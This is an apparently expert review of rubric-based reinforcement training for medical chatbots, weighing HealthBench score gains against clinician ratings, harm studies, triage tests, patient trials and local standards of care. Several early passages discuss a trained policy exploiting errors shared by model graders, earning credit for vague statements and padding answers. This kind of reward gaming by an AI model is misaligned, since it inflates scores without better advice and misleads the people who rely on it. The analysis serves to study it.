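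The policy could also have learned to exploit errors that several graders share. The improvement also appeared when GPT-4.1 was the grader, so it doesn't come only from mistakes peculiar to Qwen3-32B. But both graders could accept a vague statement where a criterion requires specific content.

Fan and Yoon devised a way to detect such errors. They used GPT-5.5 to make two edited copies of each of 1,000 training answers that had received credit for a particular criterion. GPT-5.5 removed everything that met the criterion from one copy, leaving the generic statements, and removed generic statements from the other, leaving the required content.

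| Grader | Still gives credit without the required content | Still gives credit without the generic statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Removing the content that should have earned credit made surprisingly little difference. These figures aren't general error rates, because some answers may already have lacked the content and GPT-5.5 may have left traces of it in others. Running the same test on the self-graded policy's answers, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, would help show how much of the score of 50.0 depends on what the answers contain.

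Telling all three explanations apart takes a combination of changes to the test. For each explanation, the table gives the result to expect if that explanation accounts for the whole gain.

| New test of the trained policy | Better medicine | House style | Shared grader errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians mark the answers against HealthBench's criteria | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain shrinks |
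| The same grader applies criteria from physicians unconnected with HealthBench | Gain remains | Gain shrinks | Gain remains |
| Unconnected physicians write the criteria and mark the answers | Gain remains | Gain shrinks | Gain shrinks |

A researcher could also change one fact in a question and check whether the advice changes. Fan and Yoon train on such pairs of questions, for example changing a patient's age from 40 to 60, and give each version its own rubric. If the feverish two-year-old became a six-week-old, a policy with sound medical judgment would send the family to hospital at once, while one that relied on a standard style of answer might give nearly the same list of advice for both children.

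Lyu and colleagues provide some evidence from a different test, LLMEval-Med, whose questions come from health records and expert-written scenarios. The last column gives the average score on the three parts they used, which cover reasoning, safety and ethics, and language understanding.

| Model | HealthBench-Hard | LLMEval-Med average |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2 | 34.7 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B after rubric training | 33.4 | 65.8 |
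| o3 | 31.6 | 65.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.5 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 16.2 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.0 | 58.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.1 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B before rubric training | 15.0 | 58.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 score about half as high as Baichuan-M2 on HealthBench-Hard but beat it on LLMEval-Med. A high HealthBench-Hard score is therefore a poor guide to how a model will do on another medical test. The tests may measure different skills, so these results don't prove that house style explains the high scores.

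Comparing the same model before and after training is more informative. Rubric training raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's LLMEval-Med average by nearly 8 points, so the model learned something that earns credit under other experts' criteria. The largest part of that gain was in safety and ethics. LLMEval-Med, like the training, uses a model to judge answers, so errors shared by the two graders could have contributed to the gain.

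### The dispute over benchmark-based rubrics

Lyu and colleagues single out Wang and colleagues' method, arguing that deriving rubrics automatically from a benchmark's own criteria can make a model overfit, so that it does well on the benchmark but less well on other medical questions. They make this claim in one sentence of their introduction and don't test it. Their main comparison on LLMEval-Med leaves out Wang and colleagues' model.

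Wang and colleagues defend their method by noting that they kept all 1,000 HealthBench-Hard conversations out of the examples they gave the rubric writer, and that they prompted it to write new criteria instead of copying. They also checked whether any of the 4,000 conversations they drew on were near-copies of the test conversations.

For this check, software split each text into overlapping strings of three to five characters, scored the similarity between texts from 0 to 1, and found the closest HealthBench-Hard match for each of the 4,000 conversations. Few questions had a very close match, and only a small number of conversations scored above 0.90 for the question and above 0.80 for the rubric. The policy is therefore unlikely to have gained much from copied test items, although comparing characters can miss reworded or translated cases.

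However, many of the training rubrics closely resembled a rubric in the test set, and rubrics within each set also resembled one another. Wang and colleagues conclude that their results show "generalization to unseen prompts within a common rubric framework", not robustness to entirely new kinds of rubric. They thereby concede much of the criticism, and their conclusion is hard to reconcile with their introduction, where they say the policy does not rely on reusable rubric patterns.

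They also argue from a map that places criteria with similar meanings close together. The consensus criteria form tight clusters, while those from HealthBench-Hard are scattered. They take this as a sign that the policy couldn't simply have memorised its examples. But the consensus criteria would cluster anyway, because the same 34 sentences recur. Most of the criteria that the rubric writer could use as examples each belong to a single conversation, and the map leaves these out.

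The strongest evidence that HealthBench's physician-written criteria were not essential to the gain comes from replacing them. In one version, four language models wrote the example criteria, and a filter compared candidates in pairs and kept the better ones. After 140 training steps, the resulting policy scored 15.6, compared with 15.3 for a policy trained with the physicians' criteria as examples. The replacements cost about 80 times as much ($4,000 per thousand rubrics instead of $50).

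*ConRub-Med* suggests the same conclusion, since its small model, trained on model-written criteria, did about as well on HealthBench-Hard as the best policy from Wang and colleagues.

However, removing the examples doesn't remove every trace of the benchmark. Wang and colleagues' standard rubric-writing prompt specifies criteria on HealthBench's five axes (accuracy, completeness, communication, context awareness and instruction following) and uses its weight range of −10 to +10. If they used the same prompt for the version with model-written examples, its rubrics would still have followed the benchmark's design. HealthBench may also have been in the language models' training data, since it has been public since May 2025.

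The defence is therefore strong against the claim that test items leaked into training, but not against the claim that the policy learned the style of answer the benchmark rewards. Either team could take the simple next step of scoring the policy on LLMEval-Med.

### HealthBench-Hard scores since May 2025

The highest score in the table rose from 32 to 50 in 2025, and none of the table's 2026 results is higher. The team that built or trained each model reported its score.

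| Date | Model | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 32 | OpenAI |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 46.2 | OpenAI |
| September 2025 | Baichuan-M2 | 34.7 | Baichuan |
| Later in 2025 | Qwen3-32B, self-graded | 50.0 | Ye and colleagues |
| Later in 2025 | A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model | 44.7 | Jin and colleagues |
| 2026 | Baichuan-M3 | 44.4 | Baichuan |
| 2026 | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, trained on model-written rubrics | 39.0 | *ConRub-Med* |

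Several papers report GPT-5's score of 46.2, but at least two of them didn't measure it themselves. Ye and colleagues took it from OpenAI's announcement, and Wang and colleagues, who had no direct access to GPT-5, copied it from *Baichuan-M2*.

The self-graded model's 3.8-point lead over GPT-5 is also smaller than the range of scores that different teams report for the same model. Before training, Qwen3-32B scored 14.7 in the self-grading study, 12.0 according to Lyu and colleagues and 9.5 in *ConRub-Med*, possibly because the teams used different settings, such as whether the model wrote out its reasoning first. The lead is therefore too small to rank the two models, but the 35-point gain over the untrained model is far too large for such differences to explain.

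OpenAI's newer results are hard to compare with the rest of this series because the company now also reports HealthBench scores adjusted for answer length. An adjusted score could fall below an older one even if the model's answers were no worse. Most of the 2026 results come from much smaller models than GPT-5, so the table can't show whether the best possible score has stopped rising.

### HealthBench Professional and hidden tests

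In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a public test of tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot. It deducts points for long answers, which reduces the benefit of covering as many topics as possible, a habit that policies learn from HealthBench.

Developers also can't have trained earlier models on a new test's published items, but that advantage fades once the test is public. NAVER already uses HealthBench Professional for the headline score of KMed-31B, its rubric-trained model, so other developers have a reason to aim for high scores on it too. OpenAI produced both HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, so they may reward some of the same habits, and a model that has learned the style HealthBench rewards could start with an advantage on HealthBench Professional.

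An organiser could instead keep the test conversations and criteria secret and run each developer's model on them. This would prevent direct training on the items and make it harder to write rubrics in the test's style. Developers could still submit many versions and keep the one that scored best, unless the organiser limited attempts. If a model ran only on a company's own servers, the organiser would have to send the questions to the company, which could keep them.

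Outsiders can't find mistakes in a benchmark's scoring criteria if the criteria are secret. The Japanese reviewers who corrected scoring mistakes in HealthBench could do this only because OpenAI had published the rubrics. Ye and colleagues likewise argue that hidden parts of a benchmark make transparent evaluation more important.

A rotating test would avoid some of this conflict. The organiser would use a secret set for a limited period, then publish it for inspection and replace it with a new one. The physicians' time could be affordable. Lyu and colleagues paid about $2.16 to have physicians revise each model-written rubric, so 1,000 rubrics would cost about $2,160, or $21,600 if the physicians took ten times as long. The organiser would also have to pay for new conversations. To test for house style as well as memorisation, it would need to recruit different physicians for each set.

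## Whether higher rubric scores mean better care

A higher rubric score can help a patient only if the criteria describe good medicine, the user notices and understands the important advice, and acting on it improves their health. Some of the gain can disappear at each of these steps.

Suppose 1,000 parents each ask about a feverish two-year-old, and 200 of the children have stopped passing urine and need hospital care. In this made-up example, rubric training raises the share of answers that mention this danger sign from 40% to 90%. It also makes the answers longer, so the share of parents who notice the warning when an answer includes it falls from 80% to 60%. Of the parents who notice it, 70% take their child to hospital because of it, and a quarter of those children avoid serious illness as a result.

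| Among the 200 children who need hospital care | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answer names the sign | 80 | 180 |
| Parent notices it | 64 | 108 |
| Parent goes to hospital because of it | 45 | 76 |
| Child avoids serious illness | 11 | 19 |

The answers meet the criterion more than twice as often, but only eight more children avoid serious illness. If the share of parents who notice the sign fell to 35% instead of 60%, there would be no benefit.

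Clinicians' opinions of the answers aren't in the table because they don't change what happens to the child, but they are a useful check on the rubric. If clinicians who haven't seen the criteria dislike high-scoring answers, the criteria have probably missed something. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, model judges mostly preferred the untrained model's answers when they judged without the rubric, which is already some reason for concern.

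### Clinicians' ratings of the answers

Some of the most favourable figures come from OpenAI, which has a conflict of interest because it built the benchmarks, organised the physician reviews and makes the products. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free service for verified US clinicians. Physicians scored 43.7, even with unlimited time and internet access.

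Both numbers are rubric scores, so they don't measure whether clinicians would prefer the model's answers. A physician may leave out something any colleague would know, which lowers the score without making the answer less useful. But the choice of questions probably put the models at a disadvantage. The Decoder reports that about a third of the examples came from doctors deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses, and that OpenAI overrepresented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5.

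Before launching the service, OpenAI had physician advisers test 6,924 conversations in their daily work. They rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, according to the company's statement in TechTarget. If each conversation counts once, about 28 did not get that rating. This test is closer to real use than a benchmark, but a physician who asks a question may not know what a complete answer would include, so a response that omits an important test can look safe and accurate. The figure also has no comparison group, such as answers from colleagues.

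The panel of physicians that reviewed 3,500 responses for OpenAI also rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher than answers written by other physicians. The panel considered accuracy, communication, completeness, instruction following and how much each answer would help with a health decision. The first four are also HealthBench axes, so the panel partly judged qualities that OpenAI's rubrics already reward.

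OpenAI also reports that, in its own monitoring of live conversations, the share of health responses with at least one possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months. A fall from 10% to 2.9% and a fall from 1% to 0.29% are both 71% reductions, so the percentage alone doesn't show how many users still receive false claims.

The June 2026 *Nature Medicine* study that OpenEvidence disputed also used blinded clinicians. Vishwanath and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 against OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, another tool for clinicians. CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* reports that the researchers used MedQA, 500 HealthBench items and 100 real clinical queries, and that twelve practising US clinicians made 1,800 annotations without knowing which system had written each answer.

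The general models beat the clinical tools on both HealthBench and the real queries. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports HealthBench scores of 88.0% for GPT, 79.3% for Gemini and 77.0% for Claude, compared with 62.6% for OpenEvidence and 61.3% for UpToDate. These scores aren't comparable with most published HealthBench results. Baichuan, for example, lists GPT-5.2 at 63.3 on the full benchmark, so the two teams probably sampled or scored the conversations differently.

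The rubric scores agreed with the blinded clinicians, which is good evidence that HealthBench measures something clinicians value. It is weaker evidence about training, because the five systems differ in many ways besides their rubric scores. A model trained to score higher could still gain points in ways clinicians dislike. Spichak, a correspondent for the medical journal publisher JMIR, notes that there is little independent evaluation or real-world data on whether either kind of system improves patients' health.

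### Harm from following the advice

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured the harm that could result if a clinician followed a model's advice exactly and did nothing else. They adapted 100 cases from questions that primary care physicians had sent to specialists at Stanford, and made ten variants of each by changing details that shouldn't affect the advice. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions across the cases on a scale from 1 to 9, where 9 means that omitting the action could cause severe harm and 1 means that taking it could. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians who rated the action agreed.

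The main analysis covered 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across these systems, compared with 37% if the clinician did nothing.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out a necessary test. This is a point in favour of rubric training, which improves completeness more reliably than it improves any other quality. Wu and colleagues found that prompting general models to be complete improved their scores, and that penalising length hardly changed the systems' ranking.

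However, some of the omissions may not matter in practice, because the grading model often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. A physician could infer the action, but a parent might not.

NOHARM also treats serious errors differently from HealthBench. Its overall score weights each action by the harm that omitting it could cause, with severe harm counting three times as much as moderate harm and 24 times as much as mild harm. In HealthBench, two 5-point facts can make up for a missing 10-point danger sign. A developer could use weights closer to NOHARM's in a training rubric, but a grading mistake on a heavily weighted criterion would then distort the reward more.

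The four clinical tools did better than the best general models on NOHARM, whereas Vishwanath and colleagues found the opposite. The two studies used different questions and model versions, and possibly different clinical tools. HealthBench rankings may therefore be a poor guide to which system gives a physician the least harmful advice about a difficult case.

NOHARM covers questions from physicians. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study in which Draelos and colleagues put 222 questions from patients to versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama 3. Between 5% and 13% of the responses were unsafe, depending on the model.

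### Rare dangers in an average score

A model could give dangerous answers to a small group of users and still have a high average score. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), an analysis in *BMJ Mental Health*, identified 332 mental health conversations among HealthBench's 5,000. The last column of the table below converts the paper's percentages into approximate numbers of conversations.

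| Subject | Share of mental health conversations | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Postpartum depression | 26.8% | 89 |
| Suicidal crisis | 4.5% | 15 |
| Eating disorders | 1.5% | 5 |
| Psychosis | 0.9% | 3 |

Suppose a model averages 60 points on the rest of HealthBench but scores zero on all 15 conversations about suicidal crisis. Its overall score would be only 0.18 points lower than if it had averaged 60 on those too, a difference far smaller than the usual variation between training runs. Even its mental health average would fall by only 2.7 points.

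The analysis compared mental health scores with overall scores on a sample of 500 conversations. Depending on the system, the mental health score ranged from 3.4 points below the overall score to 4.7 points above it. That is reassuring about mental health as a whole, but it provides little evidence about how the systems handle suicidal crisis, because the mental health average depends much more on postpartum depression.

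Reporting a separate score for each subject would help only if each subject had enough conversations. If scores on individual conversations have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of their average is about 8 points with 15 conversations and about 17 with 3. A developer who wants to know whether training made answers to suicidal users safer would need to write many more conversations with such users. HealthBench also has so few examples of psychosis that a policy trained on it learns how to respond to psychosis mainly from conversations about other subjects.

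### Triage tests of ChatGPT Health

An average score can also hide how well a model handles emergencies. In February 2026, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, led by Ashwin Ramaswamy, published a test of ChatGPT Health, which had launched the month before. The test is relevant here because clinicians' criteria helped shape the product. According to the Russian technology site iXBT's *260 врачей из 60 стран проверили 600 тысяч ответов ChatGPT Health*, physicians' feedback influenced when ChatGPT Health advises users to see a professional, and many of the same physicians worked on HealthBench.

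The researchers wrote 60 scenarios from 21 specialties, and three physicians decided how urgently each patient needed care. They tested ChatGPT Health on 16 versions of each scenario, varying details such as the patient's race or lack of insurance, for a total of 960 interactions (TechBriefly's *ChatGPT Health fails to triage 52% of true emergencies* (2026)). ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 52% of emergencies. It handled textbook emergencies such as strokes well but had trouble when the danger was less obvious, Ramaswamy said in Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*. It also sent about 65% of non-urgent cases to a doctor, according to Digital Health Insights (2026), so making it more cautious in every case would not have fixed its triage.

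In one scenario, ChatGPT Health explained the danger of early respiratory failure but advised the patient to wait. That answer could meet a criterion such as "Recognises signs of respiratory failure" despite its dangerous advice.

The 52% figure comes from only 64 of the 960 interactions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, traced it to the four scenarios for which an emergency department was the only acceptable answer. Two describe worsening asthma and two describe diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Each scenario had 16 versions, so the rate is 33 out of 64. On the standard versions of those four, ChatGPT Health made one mistake, and across the standard versions of all 60 scenarios its advice was acceptable 80% of the time.

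In the original test, the model also had to choose one of four letters and could not ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in their region, but they tested other models with different formats. On an asthma case they had written, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency letter in 25 attempts, but it recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in its own words.

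That result didn't hold for the original scenarios. The researchers gave all 60 to six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how often the advice was too hesitant to send the patient to hospital in the four emergencies, and how often it was acceptable across all 60 scenarios.

| Question and answer format | Too little care in the four emergencies | Acceptable advice in all 60 scenarios |
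|---|---|---|
| Original wording, one letter | 17% | 81.8% |
| Patient-style message, free text | 50% | 78.7% |
| Patient-style message, one letter | 21% | 84.4% |

Free text seems to have made emergency advice much worse, but every free-text failure was advice to get care the same day. The only options were "within 24–48 hours" and "emergency department now", and the model judges counted same-day care as "within 24–48 hours". Also, 60% of the free-text answers made more urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report. A patient who checked and replied might have gone to the emergency department, but the test stopped after one answer.

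The reply by Fraile Navarro and colleagues shows that 52% is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails people with emergencies. A better estimate would need many more emergency cases, whole conversations, and a record of where each patient decided to go. The reply doesn't show that the models are safe, because same-day care could still be too slow for someone with severe asthma.

### What people do with the advice

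In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues measured people's decisions directly. The Oxford-led team gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios from a set of ten that doctors had helped write. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a source of their own choice, and asked them to name a possible cause and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to seeking emergency care.

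In an Oxford study, people who used chatbots made no better decisions than those who used other methods, such as an ordinary internet search (Reuters, *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients*, 2026). The models did much better on medical tests alone than people did using them (The Decoder, *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*), so much of the medical information the models could provide did not inform people's decisions. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) also attributes the result to inaccurate and inconsistent answers.

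All three models first came out in 2024, before developers applied rubric training to health questions, so a newer model might do better. Rubric training could help if it taught the model to ask for facts that users leave out. It could also do harm by making answers longer and the decision harder to find. HealthBench scores can't show which effect is larger, because the benchmark grades replies without testing how people act on them.

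The participants were also acting out a description. Someone with real chest pain may read more carefully, or may be too frightened to read at all. They would know how the pain feels without consulting a script, but not which of their symptoms a doctor would consider important.

As part of NOHARM, Wu and colleagues had 101 US physicians write plans for six cases each: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The physicians' plans scored higher when they had access to AI, under the same rubrics and grading model used for the AI systems. But even with their medical training, they often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them, and many of the leading models scored higher alone than the physicians did with AI. When physicians did consult the chatbot, they sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case.

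If the physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than the physicians or the model did alone. Like rubric training, this calculation favors adding recommendations, because each additional one can earn points. But the scoring also deducts points for harmful actions, so the physicians probably did ignore some useful advice.

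### From better records to better health

The only studies here that followed real patients took place at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi and the neighbouring county of Kiambu. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, used a tool called AI Consult, which checked their notes during the visit and flagged possible mistakes. The patients never used the tool.

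*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), which had co-authors from OpenAI, reported the first study. The tool was associated with 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors across nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics (Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*). According to iAfrica, two patients died whose deaths might have been prevented if the clinicians had followed the tool's alerts.

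A randomised trial then tested whether the tool improved patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, which ran on the May 2025 version of GPT-4o. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, judged by experts. The analysis covered 9,347 patients, most of them with fevers or infections.

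| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.0% | 2.2% | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Experts consider the recorded diagnosis appropriate | | | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Experts consider the treatment plan appropriate | | | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |

The raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with AI, but after adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds were 23% lower. The adjustment matters because the share of patients whose officer had the tool varied between clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If failure is more common at some clinics, the raw comparison is misleading. Either way, the results are compatible with no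 effect. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

The experts, by contrast, clearly rated the records higher when the officers had the tool. This is the best evidence here on whether answers that clinicians approve of lead to better health, and it suggests that ratings can clearly improve even when the health benefit is too small to detect. The benefit was hard to detect partly because few patients had a bad outcome to prevent, and many infections get better whichever plan the officer writes down.

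The records may also have improved more than the treatment. The tool read what the officers wrote, so it may have encouraged them to write fuller notes. The trial found no clear difference in whether patients received the right antibiotics or in how officers managed high blood pressure. Training on a rubric carries a similar risk, because the grader also has only the text.

The officers often didn't follow the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the most serious alerts and judged about 92% at least mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts considered the officers' decision on whether to follow it unjustified in 71.6% of cases. A better model would help these patients only if the officers acted on more of its advice.

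### A trial of rubric training

None of these studies of users and patients compares a rubric-trained model with the same model before that training. The Oxford study compared chatbots with other sources, and the Penda trial compared clinicians with and without a tool. With a small change to either design, researchers could test whether higher rubric scores mean better care.

A first trial could use written scenarios, as in Oxford, so that bad advice would harm nobody. Researchers would randomly assign participants to one of four groups: the model before rubric training, the same model after it, the trained model with its answers cut to the length of the untrained model's, or an internet search. All versions of the model would have the same interface and could ask questions. If participants made better decisions with the shortened answers than with the full-length ones, padding would be one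 cause of poor decisions.

The main outcome would be whether participants chose the right level of care. The researchers should count too little and too much care separately, since a model that sent everyone to hospital would never lead to participants choosing too little care. They should also include many varied emergencies rather than rely on four scenarios.

Each participant's conversation would also get a rubric score and a rating from clinicians who hadn't seen the rubric. Afterwards, participants would say what they thought the most important advice was. Together, these measures would show where any benefit was lost:

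| Result after rubric training | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Rubric score rises, but clinicians' ratings don't | The criteria or the grader reward the wrong things |
| Both rise, but participants can't name the key advice | The answers are too long or unclear |
| Participants can name it, but choose no better | They don't trust the advice or can't apply it |

A trial like this would be affordable. It would need about 350 participants per group, each making one decision, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 60% to 70% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% would take about 1,470 per group.

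A second trial could involve people with real health questions, if the first trial found no sign that either version was dangerous. A nurse would first check each person for signs of an emergency. A few days later, the researchers would ask what the person had done, and clinicians who didn't know which version the person had used would judge whether they had chosen the right level of care.

Detecting an effect on health would be much harder. If 2.0% of patients had a bad outcome with the untrained model and 1.5% with the trained one, the trial would need about 10,800 people per group. For deaths or hospital admissions, which are rarer, the Penda researchers cite simulations that put the number above 100,000. OpenAI could recruit that many people from its 230 million weekly health users, but it would also have to find out what happened to them after they used the app.

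## Whose standard of care the criteria express

Good medical advice depends on where the patient lives, so the criteria that reward it do too. Physicians who write a criterion assume, often without stating it, that certain tests and drugs are available, that certain professions may prescribe them, that the hospital is a certain distance away, and that somebody will pay. Physicians had to change many such assumptions in *JHealthBench-L*, the revision of HealthBench cases for Japan. It replaces a foreign ambulance number with Japan's 119, American blood-pressure stages with Japanese ones, and an insurer's list of approved providers with the screening that Japanese municipalities, employers and health insurers arrange. It also changes the recommended type of heparin, a drug that prevents clots, in one case.

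Replacing names isn't always enough. In one conversation about a cough syrup, a criterion deducts points for a false statement about the ingredients. The Japanese product has different ingredients, so if the reviewers had changed only the name, the criterion would have penalised a correct description of them.

### The same fever in two places

Suppose a parent writes, "My two-year-old has had a fever of 39.2 since last night but is still drinking. What should I do?" The family might live in a well-supplied city without malaria, or near a rural clinic in a region where malaria is common. A physician might write criteria like these for each place.

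| What the criterion depends on | City without malaria | Rural clinic in a malaria region |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Suggests a malaria test only after recent travel | Advises a rapid malaria test today, even if a cold seems to explain the fever |
| Drug | Explains that paracetamol can ease discomfort | Also explains that a positive test calls for the country's first-choice malaria drug, dosed by weight |
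| Who may treat | Suggests a nurse advice line or a doctor | Names the clinic's nurse or a trained community health worker |
| Distance | Lists the signs that call for an emergency department | Advises leaving at the first danger sign, because the journey takes hours |
| Who pays | Mentions checking what the family's insurance covers | Mentions free testing, if public clinics offer it, and the cost of transport |

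These differences can reverse the ranking of two answers. Suppose both rubrics give 10 points for naming the danger signs. The city rubric adds 6 points for explaining home care and deducts 4 for advising a malaria test without asking about travel. The rural rubric adds 10 points for advising a test today and deducts 8 for advising the parent to wait at home without a test.

| Answer | City rubric | Rural rubric |
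|---|---|---|
| Danger signs, then two days of care at home | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Danger signs, then a malaria test today | 0.38 | 1.00 |

The message doesn't include where the family lives. If the policy can give only one of these two answers, then with these scores home care earns the higher average reward unless over 41% of the training rubrics for such messages are written for a malaria region. Rubrics from a panel of mostly city physicians could therefore train the policy to give advice that is dangerous elsewhere, even if every criterion was correct for the place its writer had in mind.

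### Who wrote the rubrics

The 262 physicians who wrote HealthBench's criteria have practised in 60 countries and, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, across 26 specialties. Becker's Hospital Review names 13 who work at US health systems, compared with the four or so per country that an even spread would give. The US total may be much higher, because the list included only physicians with such affiliations. A physician who has practised in a country may have left it years ago, or may know only its largest hospitals.

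A language model generated most of the conversations from material that physicians had listed, so a country with few physicians on the panel probably had little influence on either the questions or the criteria.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between individual physicians accounted for little of the variation in marks. This is weak evidence that a physician's background hardly matters, because they analysed the consensus criteria, which are general enough to suit many countries. The physicians were also judging whether an answer met a criterion, not whether the criterion was right for their own country.

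Surgery and internal medicine were the largest specialties among the 111 reviewers in *ClinAlign*. Lyu and colleagues report the reviewers' specialties and seniority but not their countries. The questions came from users of general chatbots, so a reviewer could easily have been judging advice for someone in a different health system. The principles drawn from the rubrics leave most local details to GPT-5.1. If the user doesn't mention a country, the criteria will reflect whichever one GPT-5.1 assumes.

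The company's own clinical experts selected and weighted the criteria for *Baichuan-M2*, but the paper does not report how many experts there were or where they were based. The developers state that the patient records behind their simulator reflect real disease prevalence. Prevalence varies between countries, so a policy trained with records that are realistic for one population can give poor advice to another.

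All three accounts leave out how many criteria came from physicians in each country, and whether those physicians worked in city hospitals or rural clinics. Without that information, outsiders can't estimate how often the rubrics assume a nearby hospital or a well-stocked pharmacy. *ClinConsensus* adds that HealthBench's developers haven't reported how many of the conversations are in each language.

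### What the global health theme measures

HealthBench's global health theme tests whether advice suits local conditions. If the theme's 1,097 conversations were spread evenly across 60 countries, each country would have about 18. A model could then do badly on every conversation from one country with almost no effect on its theme score.

Wang and colleagues greatly improved their small model's score on this theme in HealthBench-Hard, although they had trained it on Chinese medical consultations.

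| Training consultations | Global health | All themes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| 2,082 | 30.2 | 27.5 |
| About 8,000 | 34.6 | 33.6 |
| 28,000 | 41.9 | 37.3 |

The result shows that a developer can raise this score without consultations from many countries. The reward came from rubrics that DeepSeek-R1 modelled on HealthBench's and didn't measure agreement with the Chinese doctors, so the standard that transferred was largely that of HealthBench's physicians, who also wrote the test. The result therefore isn't evidence that Chinese standards of care suit the rest of the world.

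This method could apply the wrong local standard during training. For a Chinese parent's question about fever, DeepSeek-R1 might have received example criteria written for a family in another country, and then included a drug or service that the parent couldn't get.

As with the other themes, much of the 34.8-point gain probably came from fuller answers. The policy may also have learned useful general behaviors, such as asking where the user lives or suggesting alternatives when a test is unavailable. The theme score combines these behaviors with local knowledge, so it can't show whether the policy would recommend the right malaria drug for a Kenyan clinic.

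A more direct test keeps the patient the same and changes the local standard. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) builds such a test from *BMJ Best Practice*, a clinical reference work with US and international editions. A language model compared the two editions on 82 topics and found 731 differences, such as a different first-choice drug or diagnostic threshold. Each difference became a patient case with two sets of criteria, one for each edition.

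Web search narrowed the shortfall of Google's Gemini models on the international criteria by 4.2 percentage points. The models did much better when the researchers gave them the relevant guideline. A model therefore needs information about local clinical practice as well as the patient's location. The international edition draws mainly on guidelines from the US, the UK, Europe and Oceania, so the test provides little evidence of how models would perform at a rural clinic in a malaria region.

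Physicians who reviewed a model's guidance at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya found that it matched local guidelines in 1,455 of 1,469 records (*Safety of a large language model based clinical decision support*). That system worked inside the clinics' record software, so it probably had far more information about the setting than a chatbot gets from a parent's message.

### Expert opinion and clinical guidelines

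In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) criticise HealthBench for relying on physicians' opinions instead of the strongest clinical evidence. They argue that this can turn regional biases and personal habits into scoring rules. They consider the problem worst in low- and middle-income countries, where local guidelines may differ from the criteria, and point out that HealthBench contains little on neglected tropical diseases.

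One proposal is for developers to link each criterion to a particular version of a clinical guideline and give more weight to recommendations with stronger evidence, as rated by GRADE, a standard system for judging medical evidence. It also includes rules that let local circumstances override the usual recommendation, and rewards that take account of what later happened to patients.

The critique identifies a risk but doesn't measure its effect on models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a review of twelve African evaluation projects, classes the critique as a benchmark assessment done without running any models. The critique therefore can't show whether a policy trained on physicians' criteria gives worse advice in Kenya than one trained on guidelines.

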